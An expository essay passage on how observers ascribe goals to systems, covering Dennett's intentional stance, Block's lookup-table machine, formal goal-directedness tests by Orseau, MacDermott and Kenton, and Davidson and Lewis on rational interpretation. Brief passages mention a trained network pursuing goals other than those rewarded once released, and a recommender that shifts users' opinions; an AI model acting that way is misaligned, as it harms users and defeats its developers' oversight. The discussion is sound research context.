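He also imagines a human and a Martian competing to predict events. The human hears a woman on the telephone tell her husband, who is coming home within the hour with his boss, to buy wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating every stage of the journey, including the braking that prevents a collision five miles away. The Martian cannot understand how the human managed with so little information.

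The Martian predicts at least as well as the human, and with enough calculation he could also work out what would have happened if the husband had taken another road. But he would need a new calculation for each road, while the human can use one short description for all of them.

### When a pattern is real

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, uses the length of descriptions to define when a pattern exists. He considers pictures made of ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white dots, starting with black, so the picture shows five black bars. A computer adds errors to each picture by printing some dots in the wrong colour.

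Sending such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. A sender can often use fewer by describing the bars and then listing the exceptions. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

Suppose nine dots are wrong. Ten bits are enough to give the position of one dot, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ is more than 900, so the exceptions cost 90 bits and the whole description is much shorter than 900. Now suppose that 225 dots are wrong, a quarter of the total. Listing them one at a time would take 2,250 bits, which is worse than sending the picture. But the sender and receiver could agree in advance on a numbering of all possible sets of 225 dots. The sender then has to transmit only one number, whose length in bits is about

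$$\log_2 \binom{900}{225} \approx 725$$

Describing the bars and the number of exceptions adds a little, but the total stays below 900 bits, so the bars are real despite the errors. If half the dots are wrong, specifying which ones takes about 895 bits, and describing the bars and the number of exceptions uses up the remaining 5 or so. The bars are then no longer there, even if the same program printed the picture.

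A sender cannot shorten the description of a messy picture by naming it "F" and transmitting that one letter. The system must be able to describe any picture, and if every possible picture had a name, the names would be as long as the dot-by-dot lists.

This criterion alone does not separate agents from other things. Over a thousand alarms, "locks the north door" would be a short description of both the bolt and the guard. Ascribing a goal to the guard shortens the description further only when the record is more varied, with jammed locks, breaking glass and radio messages. One statement about what he wants can then replace a long list of rules.

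The intentional stance can save a huge amount of calculation, even for an observer who knows all the physics. Dennett illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of patterns on the grid. An observer could predict its next move with certainty by calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. She could instead work out the best move in her head and predict that the computer will play it, and she would usually be right.

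But to do this she needs a key that translates arrangements of cells into chess moves, and with a sufficiently elaborate key she might find chess in almost anything. The philosopher Tyler Millhouse addresses this problem with a stricter criterion. According to Geometry Matters, he holds that a pattern is less likely to be real the more complex the interpretation it requires.

### Two observers, two patterns

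Different observers can find different patterns in the same data. In Dennett's example, Jones bets on the next dot by assuming that the dots form simple bars, and he expects to be wrong fairly often. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as error, so he is wrong only 5 per cent of the time, but each prediction takes him much more work. Both can make money if they choose odds that allow for their mistakes, and Jones may make more because he can place more bets. Jones's pattern is not an illusion, although it is less accurate than Brown's.

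Rival accounts of a person's beliefs and desires can conflict more seriously. Suppose one supervisor thinks that the guard wants to keep thieves out, and another thinks that he wants to impress the management. For each of 200 alarms, they predict whether he will lock the north door:

| Predictions | Number of alarms |
|---|---|
| They agree and are both right | 165 |
| They agree and are both wrong | 5 |
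| They disagree and the first is right | 15 |
| They disagree and the second is right | 15 |

Each supervisor is wrong 20 times, or 10 per cent of the time. If the second were always right when a manager was in the building, the supervisors could combine their accounts into a better one. But their 30 disagreements may follow no such pattern. Dennett thinks that in a case like this, there need be no deeper fact about which account describes what the guard really wants. The supervisors may choose between the accounts on practical grounds.

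The philosopher Donald Davidson also accepts that more than one interpretation can fit a person, but he compares them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which express the same temperature in different numbers. Dennett thinks this comparison understates how much interpretations can differ. Switching between the scales never changes how someone would bet on the weather, but two interpretations can lead to different predictions about something as serious as whether a person will kill herself.

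An observer can still be wrong. If she has to invent a new excuse each time a prediction fails, her description grows until it is no shorter than the record. There may also be less room for rival accounts than Dennett supposes. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* describes a technique that takes data from a repeatable random process and produces a minimal model that predicts as well as any pattern in the data allows. The review adds that nobody had yet proved this model unique. Even if it is unique, an observer may prefer a cruder account that is quicker to use, and the minimal model might not mention beliefs or desires.

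### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that behaves intelligently without reasoning. Its programmers write down in advance every sensible conversation that could take place within a certain time. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and prints the next line. An observer could predict its replies by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, but only the programmers have done any thinking. A robot guard could work the same way, using a table that gives an action for every possible history. The table would be a policy in the formal sense.

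*True Believers* offers material for a reply. Dennett observes that when engineers increase a system's range of inputs or behaviour by a tenth, its internal complexity tends to grow by orders of magnitude. A brain is compact and fast, so it must rely on general principles that it can apply to new cases. If a person could make any of 1,000 sensible remarks at each of 30 turns, the table would need about $10^{90}$ entries, far more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe.

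For any machine that could actually be built, then, flexible and sensible behaviour is good evidence that it contains more than a lookup table. But Block's argument only requires his machine to be conceivable. By Dennett's definition, the machine would have beliefs if it existed. People who find that absurd have a reason to reject the definition, though they can still accept successful prediction as evidence of belief.

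The machine also shows that prediction captures only part of the difference between following a policy and conforming to it. The supervisor can distinguish a guard who wants to stop thieves from one who steps outside to smoke, because they will act differently when the cigarettes run out. But the reasoning guard and the table never act differently, so she cannot tell them apart by their behaviour. Dennett doesn't require a system to consult the rules that describe it. In *Real Patterns*, he compares rules of thought to the principles of aerodynamics, which birds' wings conform to although nothing in a wing represents them.

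### Does the goal depend on the observer?

In 1971, Dennett wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict its behaviour. This suggests that the guard has a goal relative to his supervisor but not relative to a Martian, and that a machine might lose its goals once engineers understood its circuits.

Dennett later admitted that he had invited this reading, but he rejected it. An observer can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but not how well its predictions turn out. A chess player who refuses to treat the computer as an opponent will probably lose. Astrologers also find elaborate patterns in human affairs, but Dennett remarks that people have got rich only by selling those patterns to others, never by betting on them.

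This is a good answer to the charge that goals are merely in the eye of the beholder, since a pattern still exists even if the Martian can do without it. But some things about goals do depend on the observer. When two conflicting accounts predict equally well, Dennett leaves the choice to the observer's interests. The supervisors with 20 errors each can agree on the objective fact that both accounts work, but no fact settles which goal the guard has.

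### Which goals are likely?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo accepts that treating something as an agent is a modelling choice, useful at some levels of description. But he objects that the intentional stance helps to predict a system only if the observer already knows which goals it is likely to have. People know this about one another, but not about a neural network with a trillion parameters. A theory of agency should explain, among other things, whether ideas about human goals apply to such a network.

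Dennett's travellers on the distant planet had reason to expect its creatures to seek what they need to survive, because the creatures had evolved. Training also selects a neural network for certain behaviour, but outside training the network may pursue something other than what earned it a high score. One reply to Ngo is that goals have to be compact, which leaves fewer candidates than there seem to be. Many compact goals can still fit the same observed behaviour, however, and formal versions of the intentional stance need explicit assumptions about which goals are more likely.

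Arguments that an AI system might be dangerous often predict that it will do something after its release that it never did in testing. Even if a goal predicted the system's behaviour well in the tests, that does not explain why the same goal should predict its behaviour after release, in situations unlike any tested.

In discussions among AI alignment researchers, defenders of the stance have replied that observers can require the ascribed model to predict behaviour in new situations as well as fit past behaviour. To build such a model, observers will probably need to know something about how the system works inside or what its training tends to produce. On this reply, the intentional stance still defines what it is to have a goal, and this knowledge explains why a particular ascription can be trusted in new cases.

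The reply is sound within its limits, but it concedes much of Ngo's point. Before the new situation arises, the observer's confidence has to rest on that further knowledge. The same is true of the supervisor and her guard, except that she has already learned most of what she needs to know from a lifetime among other people.

### What the agent ought to want

Dennett's procedure uses the policy that would be sensible for an agent as a guide to predicting what it will do. He predicts that if someone asked a thousand American mathematicians to multiply seven by five, more than nine hundred would answer 35. To predict this, he does not need to know anything about their brains, only that they can find the right answer and want to give it.

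When such a prediction fails, people usually reconsider what the agent knows or wants before they question its rationality. A supervisor who finds the guard's policy pointless should therefore first ask whether he has read the break-in reports. If he hasn't, the policy may seem sensible to him, and she can predict that he will change it when he reads them. If he has read them, he may want something other than to keep thieves out.

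The policy does not have to seem sensible to the observer. She starts by ascribing basic desires that she also considers worth having, such as comfort and survival, but she may ascribe a strange goal if she can explain it and it improves her predictions. Philosophers dispute how rational the agent must be for the stance to work, but each lapse in rationality she has to allow for makes the agent's next action harder to infer.

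Suppose the guard has read the reports and insists that he only wants to keep thieves out, but still locks the north door while the south door stands open. If the supervisor can find no other belief or aim that explains this, she can fall back on the design stance. Dennett describes an asylum attendant who does the same with a patient who obsessively resists every suggestion, managing him by knowing how he responds. The supervisor can still predict that the guard will go to the north door at the next alarm, so he still has a policy in the formal sense. But she now predicts him as she predicts the electric bolt, without appealing to his wish to keep thieves out.

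## Formal tests of whether a system has a goal

Dennett left observers to judge whether talk of goals predicts a system's behaviour better than a description of its mechanism does. AI researchers have since tried to replace that judgement with a calculation. One of their tests needs only a record of what the system did, another needs its policy and access to its surroundings, and a third needs experiments on the system.

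### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues compare a family of "devices", which map inputs directly to actions, with a family of "agents", which usually take the best action for some goal. The observer needs a record of the system's inputs and actions, and a model of its environment that lets her work out which actions are best for each goal.

She calculates how probable each device makes the recorded actions, then averages over all the devices, giving more weight to those she found more plausible beforehand. Call this average $M_{\text{device}}$, and let $M_{\text{agent}}$ be the corresponding average over agents. If she starts out thinking the two families equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

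$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{record}) = \frac{M_{\text{agent}}}{M_{\text{device}} + M_{\text{agent}}}$$

Orseau and colleagues test this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses each move based on the kind of square in front of it and the direction of its last move. Six kinds of square and four directions make 24 situations, and with four possible moves in each, there are $4^{24}$ fixed rules, or about 280 trillion. An agent has the goal of reaching one particular balloon, and takes a best move with probability $1 - \epsilon$ and some other move with probability $\epsilon$. The calculation averages over all values of $\epsilon$ from 0 to 1, so the observer doesn't need to know how often the agent takes a best move.

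The scores below are negative natural logarithms of $M_{\text{device}}$ and $M_{\text{agent}}$. A lower score means that the hypotheses made the record more probable.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Followed the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 |
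| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

For the triangle that went straight to a balloon, the scores differ by 6.85. The record is therefore $e^{6.85}$, or about 940, times as probable if the triangle is an agent, and

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{record}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-6.85}} \approx 0.999$$

The roundabout route is even stronger evidence of a goal, with odds of about 98,000 to 1. Its moves were worse on average, but there were many more of them, and most still brought the triangle closer to the balloon than simply reacting to the square in front would have.

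The formula only compares the two families, so it can favour one strongly even when neither did well. For the random moves, it gives a 92 per cent probability that the triangle is a device, but giving each of the four moves a probability of one quarter at every step would have scored 138.63, which is better than either family.

The guard's twelve recordings leave the test with nothing to say. Suppose a device locks the north door with some fixed probability $q$ at each alarm, and the observer considers all values of $q$ equally likely. The devices then give the record an average probability of

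$$\int_0^1 q^{12}\, dq = \frac{1}{13}$$

Suppose also that locking the north door is always the best action for an agent with the guard's goal. Such an agent locks it with probability $1 - \epsilon$, and averaging over $\epsilon$ gives 1/13 again. The probability that the guard is an agent therefore stays at one half, and would do so even after a thousand more identical recordings. The grid gives a clearer answer because the best move towards a balloon varies by location in a way that a reaction to the next square cannot match. To get such an answer about the guard, the supervisor needs alarms in which the guard's supposed goal and a simple reflex would lead to different actions.

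### The list of candidate goals

A person watching the triangle follow the walls might say that it wants to avoid bumping into them. The test could not support that conclusion, because Orseau and colleagues allowed only four goals, one for each balloon. The agent score of 45.55 shows that wanting a balloon explains the path badly, but another goal might still explain it well.

Adding one goal to the list can reverse a verdict. For the triangle that ran in circles for 25 steps, the added goal could be to reach the next square of that circle at every step. Each recorded move is then the only best one, so the record has a probability of 1/26 under an agent with this goal, after averaging over $\epsilon$. With five goals of equal weight, its probability under the agent family is at least 1/130, which is a score of 4.87. The devices still score 18.01. The same record that overwhelmingly favoured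 a device now favours an agent by about 500,000 to 1.

The goal of running in that circle is contrived, and an observer can give such goals lower prior weights because they are complex. In a version that Orseau and colleagues describe, a hypothesis that takes $\ell$ bits to write as a computer program gets a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$. If the circular goal took 19 bits more than the balloon goals, the odds in the example would be roughly even. The list of candidates then includes every goal that a program can express, and the prior weights replace the short list as the way to limit contrived goals.

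In this version, a program that works out the best route to a balloon and then takes it also counts as a device, since it turns inputs into actions. The agent description can therefore beat the device description by no more than the length of that planning program, however long the record grows. To address this, Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices for computing time as well. But agents would face no such penalty for their planning, so almost everything may then look like an agent, and they propose doubling the penalty on the length of a goal to compensate. An observer who chose a different penalty could reach a different verdict from the same record.

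The result also depends on what is assumed about how goals change. In one run, the triangle seems to head for the magenta balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. If agents must keep one goal, they score 92.14 and devices score 64.49, and the lower score makes the triangle look like a device. If agents may occasionally switch goals, their score falls to 30.30, and the triangle looks like an agent. The second assumption is reasonable, since people change their minds. But it needs a penalty for switching, because an agent that could freely adopt a new goal at every step would fit any path.

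*Formalising the intentional stance 1*, a later paper that shares an author with the agents-and-devices test, interprets the comparison differently. It treats a description by mechanism and a description by goals as two explanations of the same behaviour, not as competing hypotheses about what kind of system produced it. On this view, 0.999 measures how much better one description fits than the other, given the observer's assumptions. Orseau and colleagues also call the probability subjective. They place the thermostat on the borderline because "start heating if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple.

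### How well a goal predicts

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score for how consistently a system pursues a goal, called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better an observer can predict the system's decisions by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and then goes left or right. The goal is a utility function that assigns 1 to getting the cheese and −1 to missing it. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time.

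To predict the mouse from this goal, the observer needs some idea of how competent it is. For every level of expected utility that a policy could achieve, she takes the most random policy that achieves it, since a less random one would build in further assumptions about the mouse. ("Entropy" is the measure of randomness.) She then picks whichever of these policies predicts the mouse best. The score of a policy $\pi$ for a utility function $U$ is

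$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi \left[ \sum_D \left( \log \pi'(D \mid \text{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|} \right) \right]$$

Here $\pi'$ ranges over the most random policies and $D$ over the system's decisions. For each decision, $\text{Pa}_D$ is what the system can observe when it makes that decision, and $|D|$ is the number of options. The expectation is over what the system actually does.

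For a single decision, the most random policies choose an option with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta u}$, where $u$ is the option's expected utility. The number $\beta$ represents competence: at zero the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the better option becomes certain. The best prediction for this mouse comes from $\beta = \ln 2$, which makes the probability of going towards the cheese

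$$\frac{e^{\ln 2}}{e^{\ln 2} + e^{-\ln 2}} = \frac{2}{2 + \tfrac{1}{2}} = 0.8$$

The average log-probability of this prediction is $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 \approx -0.50$. A random guess gets $\ln \tfrac{1}{2} \approx -0.69$, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable from the goal and scores $0 - (-0.69) = 0.69$, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

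A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the range of policies includes those that do worse than chance, for which $\beta$ is negative, and one of them predicts this mouse perfectly. It is counted because a mouse can't miss the cheese every time by accident, so its behaviour must depend on where the cheese is. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who dislikes this result can put a minus sign on the scores of policies that do worse than random ones. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a signed score of this kind and compares what a system achieves with what its abilities would allow, so that a lack of skill doesn't count as a lack of goal-directedness.

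The unsigned score can mislead the guard's supervisor. Suppose every thief comes to the south door and the guard, who doesn't know this, always locks the north one. His policy is the worst possible for keeping thieves out, so he gets the maximum score of 0.69 per alarm for a goal concerning thieves. With the sign restored, he appears to be trying to let them in. An accomplice who locked the north door on purpose would get the same score, because the calculation uses the real effects of the guard's actions and doesn't account for his false belief about where thieves come from.

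### Leaving out the system's own actions

If the utility function could depend on anything, every deterministic policy would get the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the observer choose a set of target variables and allowing only utility functions of those variables. The targets can leave out the system's actions. For the mouse, the target might be whether it gets the cheese, and for the guard, whether a thief gets in.

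Suppose thieves are equally likely to try either door, and the guard cannot tell which they will try but always locks the north one. If utility may depend on which door he locks, he scores the maximum, which over twelve alarms is $12 \ln 2 \approx 8.3$. If it may depend only on whether a thief gets in, he scores zero. Both doors give him the same chance of stopping a thief, so caring about thieves would give him no reason to prefer either. But if he can hear where the thieves are and always locks that door, he scores 8.3 even when utility may depend only on whether a thief gets in.

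This removes the trivial goals by excluding a kind of content, whereas Orseau and colleagues use a short list or a penalty for complexity. However, the score then depends on what the observer thinks to measure. If the guard is really trying to impress his supervisor and her opinion is not among the targets, he may score close to zero. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for goals, since the system may still have some. They also point out that measuring a language model's goals with respect to the text it produces would tell us little, because the text consists of its actions.

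The score also depends on how hard the goal is to achieve. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a grid called CliffWorld, where a system must reach a goal square while wind pushes it towards a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to two and then three, the best policy's score fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and 16.8. The system still performed perfectly, but more policies would now do well, so its success was weaker evidence that it was pursuing the goal. With four squares, the score rose slightly to 18.9.

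They then used a neural network to search for the utility function over the squares that best predicted the same policies. The scores now stayed between about 32 and 35. The best policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal that included only those squares fitted it better than the goal it had been designed for.

That experiment bears on an objection from Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They ask how an observer can tell whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Similarly, a tennis player may want to win, or to win in under an hour. In CliffWorld, the score does distinguish between a broad and a narrow goal, but it favours the narrow one, although the designers rewarded the broad one. An observer cannot determine which goal the system has from behaviour in which both goals lead to the same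 squares. The observer would have to block the nearest squares and see whether the system went to the others.

Two of Rajcic and Søgaard's other examples are weaker objections. If there is no cheese in the grid, or if a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, random wandering is as good as any other policy. They object that all behaviour would then be equally goal-directed towards the cheese or the black hole. But it would all score zero as long as utility depends only on the cheese or the fall, and zero is the right score when no behaviour could be evidence of the goal. Their case of two mice racing for the same cheese is more serious, because the best move for each depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, only the fit between a system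 and a particular formal model of it.

### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently and it had some way of knowing this. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe doesn't meet this definition, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. Both the rock and an agent can do what is best for some outcome, but only the agent does it because of the outcome.

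In their version of the mouse example, the floor is icy. The mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

and going left gets it with probability 0.30. An experimenter now moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, or changes the ice so that the mouse usually slips, and repeats the trial until the mouse has had time to learn. If the mouse starts going left, its policy depends on what its choices lead to.

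The full procedure covers every variable in the situation. The experimenter changes the rule that governs one variable, holds everything else fixed, and checks whether the rule governing another changes in response. Two further experiments separate ends from means. In the first, the mouse's choice no longer affects anything. The mouse should then stop responding to changes in the ice and the cheese, which confirms that it was responding for the sake of the consequences. In the second, the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. It should then stop responding to changes in the ice, which shows that it wanted to be on the right only to get the cheese.

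The supervisor can do the same with the guard. Suppose he thinks thieves come from the north, and she rewires the locks so that turning the key in either door bolts the other, and makes sure he knows. If he wants the north door locked, he will now turn the key in the south door. She then installs steel shutters that keep thieves out whatever he does, and tells him about those too. If he stops caring how the locks are wired, he wanted the north door locked only to keep thieves out. If he still turns whichever key bolts the north door, he wants it locked for its own sake, or for some reason she hasn't accounted for, such as her approval. The electric bolt fails the first experiment because it will still slide out when the alarm sounds, even if she refits it so that sliding out unlocks the door.

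This test comes closer than the others to distinguishing following a policy from conforming to it, because it checks whether the guard's acts depend on what they achieve. It can also separate the ignorant guard from the accomplice. When the supervisor shows them both that thieves come from the south, the ignorant guard changes doors and the accomplice doesn't.

But a guard with a standing policy may fail the test because he sticks to that policy. On Bratman's account, planners normally tend not to reconsider their plans, and may reasonably ignore a change that would make little difference. The supervisor should therefore make changes large enough to justify reconsidering, and give the guard time to respond. If he still carries on as before, he may be acting out of habit, or he may not believe her.

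### Thermostats and their makers

A thermostat turns on a heater when the room gets cold. Suppose somebody replaces the heater with a machine that cools the room. The thermostat will keep turning the machine on, making the room even colder, so it isn't an agent by the causal definition. But if its designers had known about the cooling machine, they would have built the thermostat to turn the machine on when the room gets hot. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent.

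Kenton and colleagues say the same about systems trained by reinforcement learning. Once training ends, the learned policy is usually frozen, and it won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects. But the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment, so they count the policy and the training process together as an agent. They think simple systems often owe much of their apparent purpose to whatever made them.

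This answer fits the thermostat well, but in the guard's case it assigns the goal to an agent made up of the guard and his training school. That would not help the supervisor, who wanted to know what the guard himself is trying to do. For a frozen policy, the definition explains why the behaviour suits a purpose without implying that the policy would pursue that purpose if circumstances changed.

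An example from Kenton and colleagues shows how the causal test can reveal an influence that a diagram of the system does not show. Engineers worried that a content recommender might push users towards extreme opinions, which make people easier to predict. One proposal was to reward the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicted, instead of the user's actual clicks. This seemed to remove any reason to change the user's opinions. But if engineers build the model from data on how past users reacted to recommendations, a change in how people react will change the model and therefore what the system recommends. By the causal test, the system may still be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way, depending on where the model came from.

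### The choice of variables

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct decisions and goals, given five assumptions. One is that every agent responds optimally to each change. Another is that the experimenter can make a variable depend on its causes in any way. Few real agents or experimenters can do these things, but the procedure can still detect a decision under weaker conditions, at the risk of false positives. A third assumption is that no agents share a goal. If two guards both wanted only to keep thieves out, the procedure would count them as one agent.

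The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If she leaves theft out of her model, the procedure will identify a locked door as the guard's goal. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on this choice of variables.

MacDermott and colleagues find that the procedure's result also depends on an arbitrary choice of description. The procedure tests for changes in the rules that govern variables, but the same situation can often be described with or without separate variables for those rules. For example, the cheese's position can be described as an ordinary fact that the mouse observes or as a setting that the experimenter changes between rounds. The procedure identifies an agent only under the second description, although the mouse behaves the same way under both.

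The same is true of the guard. In the formal sense, his policy already covers histories in which the supervisor rewires the locks and tells him so, so he is still following the same policy when he turns the other key. His policy has changed only if we describe it as a rule about alarms and treat the wiring as background.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, generalise the point by arguing that we cannot decide whether a system is an agent until we settle where the system ends, which variables could cause its actions, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in its behaviour count as adapting. They call these commitments a reference frame and regard the choice of frame as arbitrary. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, unless some principle excludes that goal as meaningless.

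Their argument shows that every test needs such commitments, but not that all sets of commitments are equally good. Once the supervisor decides to ask whether the guard responds to changes in the locks, his behaviour determines the answer, which may not be the one she expected. She can also defend her choice of variables by showing how well the resulting description predicts what he does next. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as one possible principle for choosing a frame, but leave open which principle is best.

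Some researchers would rather look inside the system. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) criticises existing accounts for defining agency by what a system can do and neglecting the mechanisms that let it do so. The causal test is open to this criticism too, because a robot guard run from a lookup table, like Block's machine, would pass it if the table covered histories in which somebody announces a change. No formal definition is generally accepted yet, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) still treats precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" as work to be done.

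### What each test needs

The tests differ most in the evidence an observer must have before she can use them.

| Test | Evidence about the system | What else the observer supplies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and devices | One record of its behaviour | A model of the environment, lists of goals and devices, and their prior weights | A probability |
| Maximum entropy goal-directedness | Its policy, or many records of it | Target variables and a way to try other policies in the environment | A score of zero or more |
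| Causal test | How it responds to experiments | A set of variables and ways to change the rules that govern them | Which variables are decisions and which are goals |

The supervisor with twelve recordings can use only the first test, and she needs more varied recordings to learn anything from it. To use the second, she would have to know how often thieves get in when somebody locks the other door, and she cannot learn that from a guard who never locks it. The third is the most demanding, but it gives her the best grounds for predicting what the guard will do when circumstances change. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score applies only to the situations in which it was measured, and suggest that experiments like those of Kenton and colleagues might distinguish a system's true goals from ones that merely happened to fit its behaviour.

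### Goals that count, and goals worth having

None of these calculations contains a term for whether the goal is worth pursuing. Replacing every balloon in the grid with a bomb would not change the triangle's scores. A mouse that always seeks poison scores as high as one that always seeks cheese, and a guard who changes his habits to help thieves passes the causal test, just as one who wants to stop them does.

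The tests still exclude some goals, for reasons unrelated to whether those goals are worthwhile. Orseau and colleagues exclude goals that are not on their list, or give little weight to goals that take too long to describe. MacDermott and colleagues exclude goals about variables that the observer has not chosen, and give a score of zero to any goal that the system cannot affect. In the causal test, a variable counts as a goal only if the system changes its behaviour for the sake of that variable. A person can sincerely hope for good weather, but nothing she does affects the weather, so her behaviour provides no evidence of that hope under these tests.

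These tests are less neutral about whether an agent pursues its goal competently. The first two allow only particular kinds of mistakes. Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent is as likely to make a disastrous mistake as a trivial one, while MacDermott and colleagues assume that it makes serious mistakes less often than trivial ones. The proof behind the causal test allows no mistakes. The guard who still locks the north door after reading the break-in reports doesn't respond to the facts about where thieves come from, so the causal test gives no sign that he cares about stopping them, even if he would sincerely say that he cares about nothing else.

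## How rational, and how reasonable, an interpretable agent must be

The guard who has read the break-in reports says he wants only to keep thieves out, yet he keeps locking the north door while they use the south one. His supervisor might call him irrational, but several philosophers have argued that if an agent is too irrational, an observer has no grounds for saying it has beliefs and desires at all.

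The limit might concern how well the agent's attitudes and acts fit together, or whether its aims are worth having. Kiesewetter and Worsnip distinguish the two with an example adapted from Stephen Darwall. Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this requires a cleaver, but does not intend to use one. Everyone can agree that Jo's attitudes are incoherent without thinking there is any reason for the murder.

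### Davidson on consistency

In *Mental Events*, Davidson begins with the failure of attempts to define belief in terms of behaviour. Suppose we say a man believes there is life on Mars if he answers "Yes" when asked. This works only if he understands English, takes the sounds as a question and answers on purpose. Each of these conditions mentions another mental state, and Davidson thinks we would never finish adding them, because a belief affects what people do only in combination with their other beliefs and desires.

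An observer therefore cannot ascribe beliefs one at a time. Davidson compares the problem to measuring length. If rod A is longer than B, and B is longer than C, then A must be longer than C. If a test seemed to show that C was longer than A, we could blame the test or say that the rods were not rigid. But if we accepted that all three comparisons could be true, we could no longer assign numbers to lengths, and it would be unclear what we meant by "longer". Davidson thinks that ascribing attitudes depends on consistency in a similar way. An observer who finds an apparent contradiction can revise her view of what a person believes, wants or means, but she cannot stop looking for consistency altogether.

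Even ascribing a mistake to someone requires ascribing a background of true beliefs, because too much confusion, as Davidson puts it, "leaves nothing to be confused about". When the supervisor says a guard wrongly believes thieves come from the north, she assumes he thinks of thieves as people who enter buildings and take things. If he thought thieves were a kind of weather and doors kept out the dark, she would have little reason to say his mistake was about thieves.

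This is a good argument that a believer needs some coherence, but it does not establish how much. Davidson says only that the degree must be large. The comparison with length may also overstate what is necessary. Thomas Schwartz has shown how to derive choices from preferences that run in a circle, as Grüne-Yanoff points out in *Action Explanations Are Not Inherently Normative* (2008). Suppose a diner prefers soup to salad, salad to pie, and pie to soup. An observer can still predict which of any two dishes she will choose, so it is still meaningful to say that she prefers one to the other.

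Davidson applies the same standard to artificial agents. In *The Material Mind*, he imagines that scientists build an artificial man, Art, who is physically indistinguishable from a human being. They can explain his every movement by physics, but to find out whether he is angry, or believes that Beethoven died in Vienna, they still have to interpret what he does as they would interpret a human being. Davidson does not treat coherent behaviour as sufficient for ascribing attitudes, however. The scientists would stop ascribing them to Art if they found a radio receiver inside him through which somebody else controlled his movements, even if his behaviour was coherent.

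### Lewis's constraints

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he would respond in situations that never arise. From these facts, she must work out what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Lewis asks how the physical facts determine the mental ones, and he proposes six constraints on the answer. He is not offering a method for real observers, who never know so much.

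| Constraint | What a correct interpretation does |
|---|---|
| Charity | Gives Karl the beliefs and desires he ought to have |
| Rationalisation | Gives him beliefs and desires that provide good reasons for what he does |
| Truthfulness | Makes him and the people he talks to share a practice of speaking truthfully in his language |
| Generativity | Assigns meanings to his sentences by a finite set of rules, preferably simple ones |
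| Manifestation | Makes what he is disposed to say generally match what he believes, unless he has a reason to deceive |
| Triangle | Gives him the same beliefs and desires whether we state them in his language or in ours |

Charity and Rationalisation apply even to a creature that cannot speak. For Rationalisation, Lewis uses expected utility: given the beliefs and desires ascribed to Karl, what he did should come out at least as good as anything else he could have done. As the guard's case showed, this leaves too many possibilities, because different beliefs and goals can make the same act rational. Charity narrows them down. In the version Lewis prefers, there must be some way $m$ of forming beliefs from evidence, and some set of basic values $v$, that Karl and his interpreters roughly share:

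$$m(\text{our evidence}) \approx \text{our beliefs} \qquad m(\text{Karl's evidence}) \approx \text{Karl's beliefs}$$

$$v(\text{our beliefs}) \approx \text{our desires} \qquad v(\text{Karl's beliefs}) \approx \text{Karl's desires}$$

Karl may therefore disagree with his interpreters about a great deal, but mostly because he has different evidence. Even with the same evidence, his beliefs and desires would match theirs only approximately, since his upbringing may have taught him to like raw eel or failed to teach him to avoid hasty generalisations.

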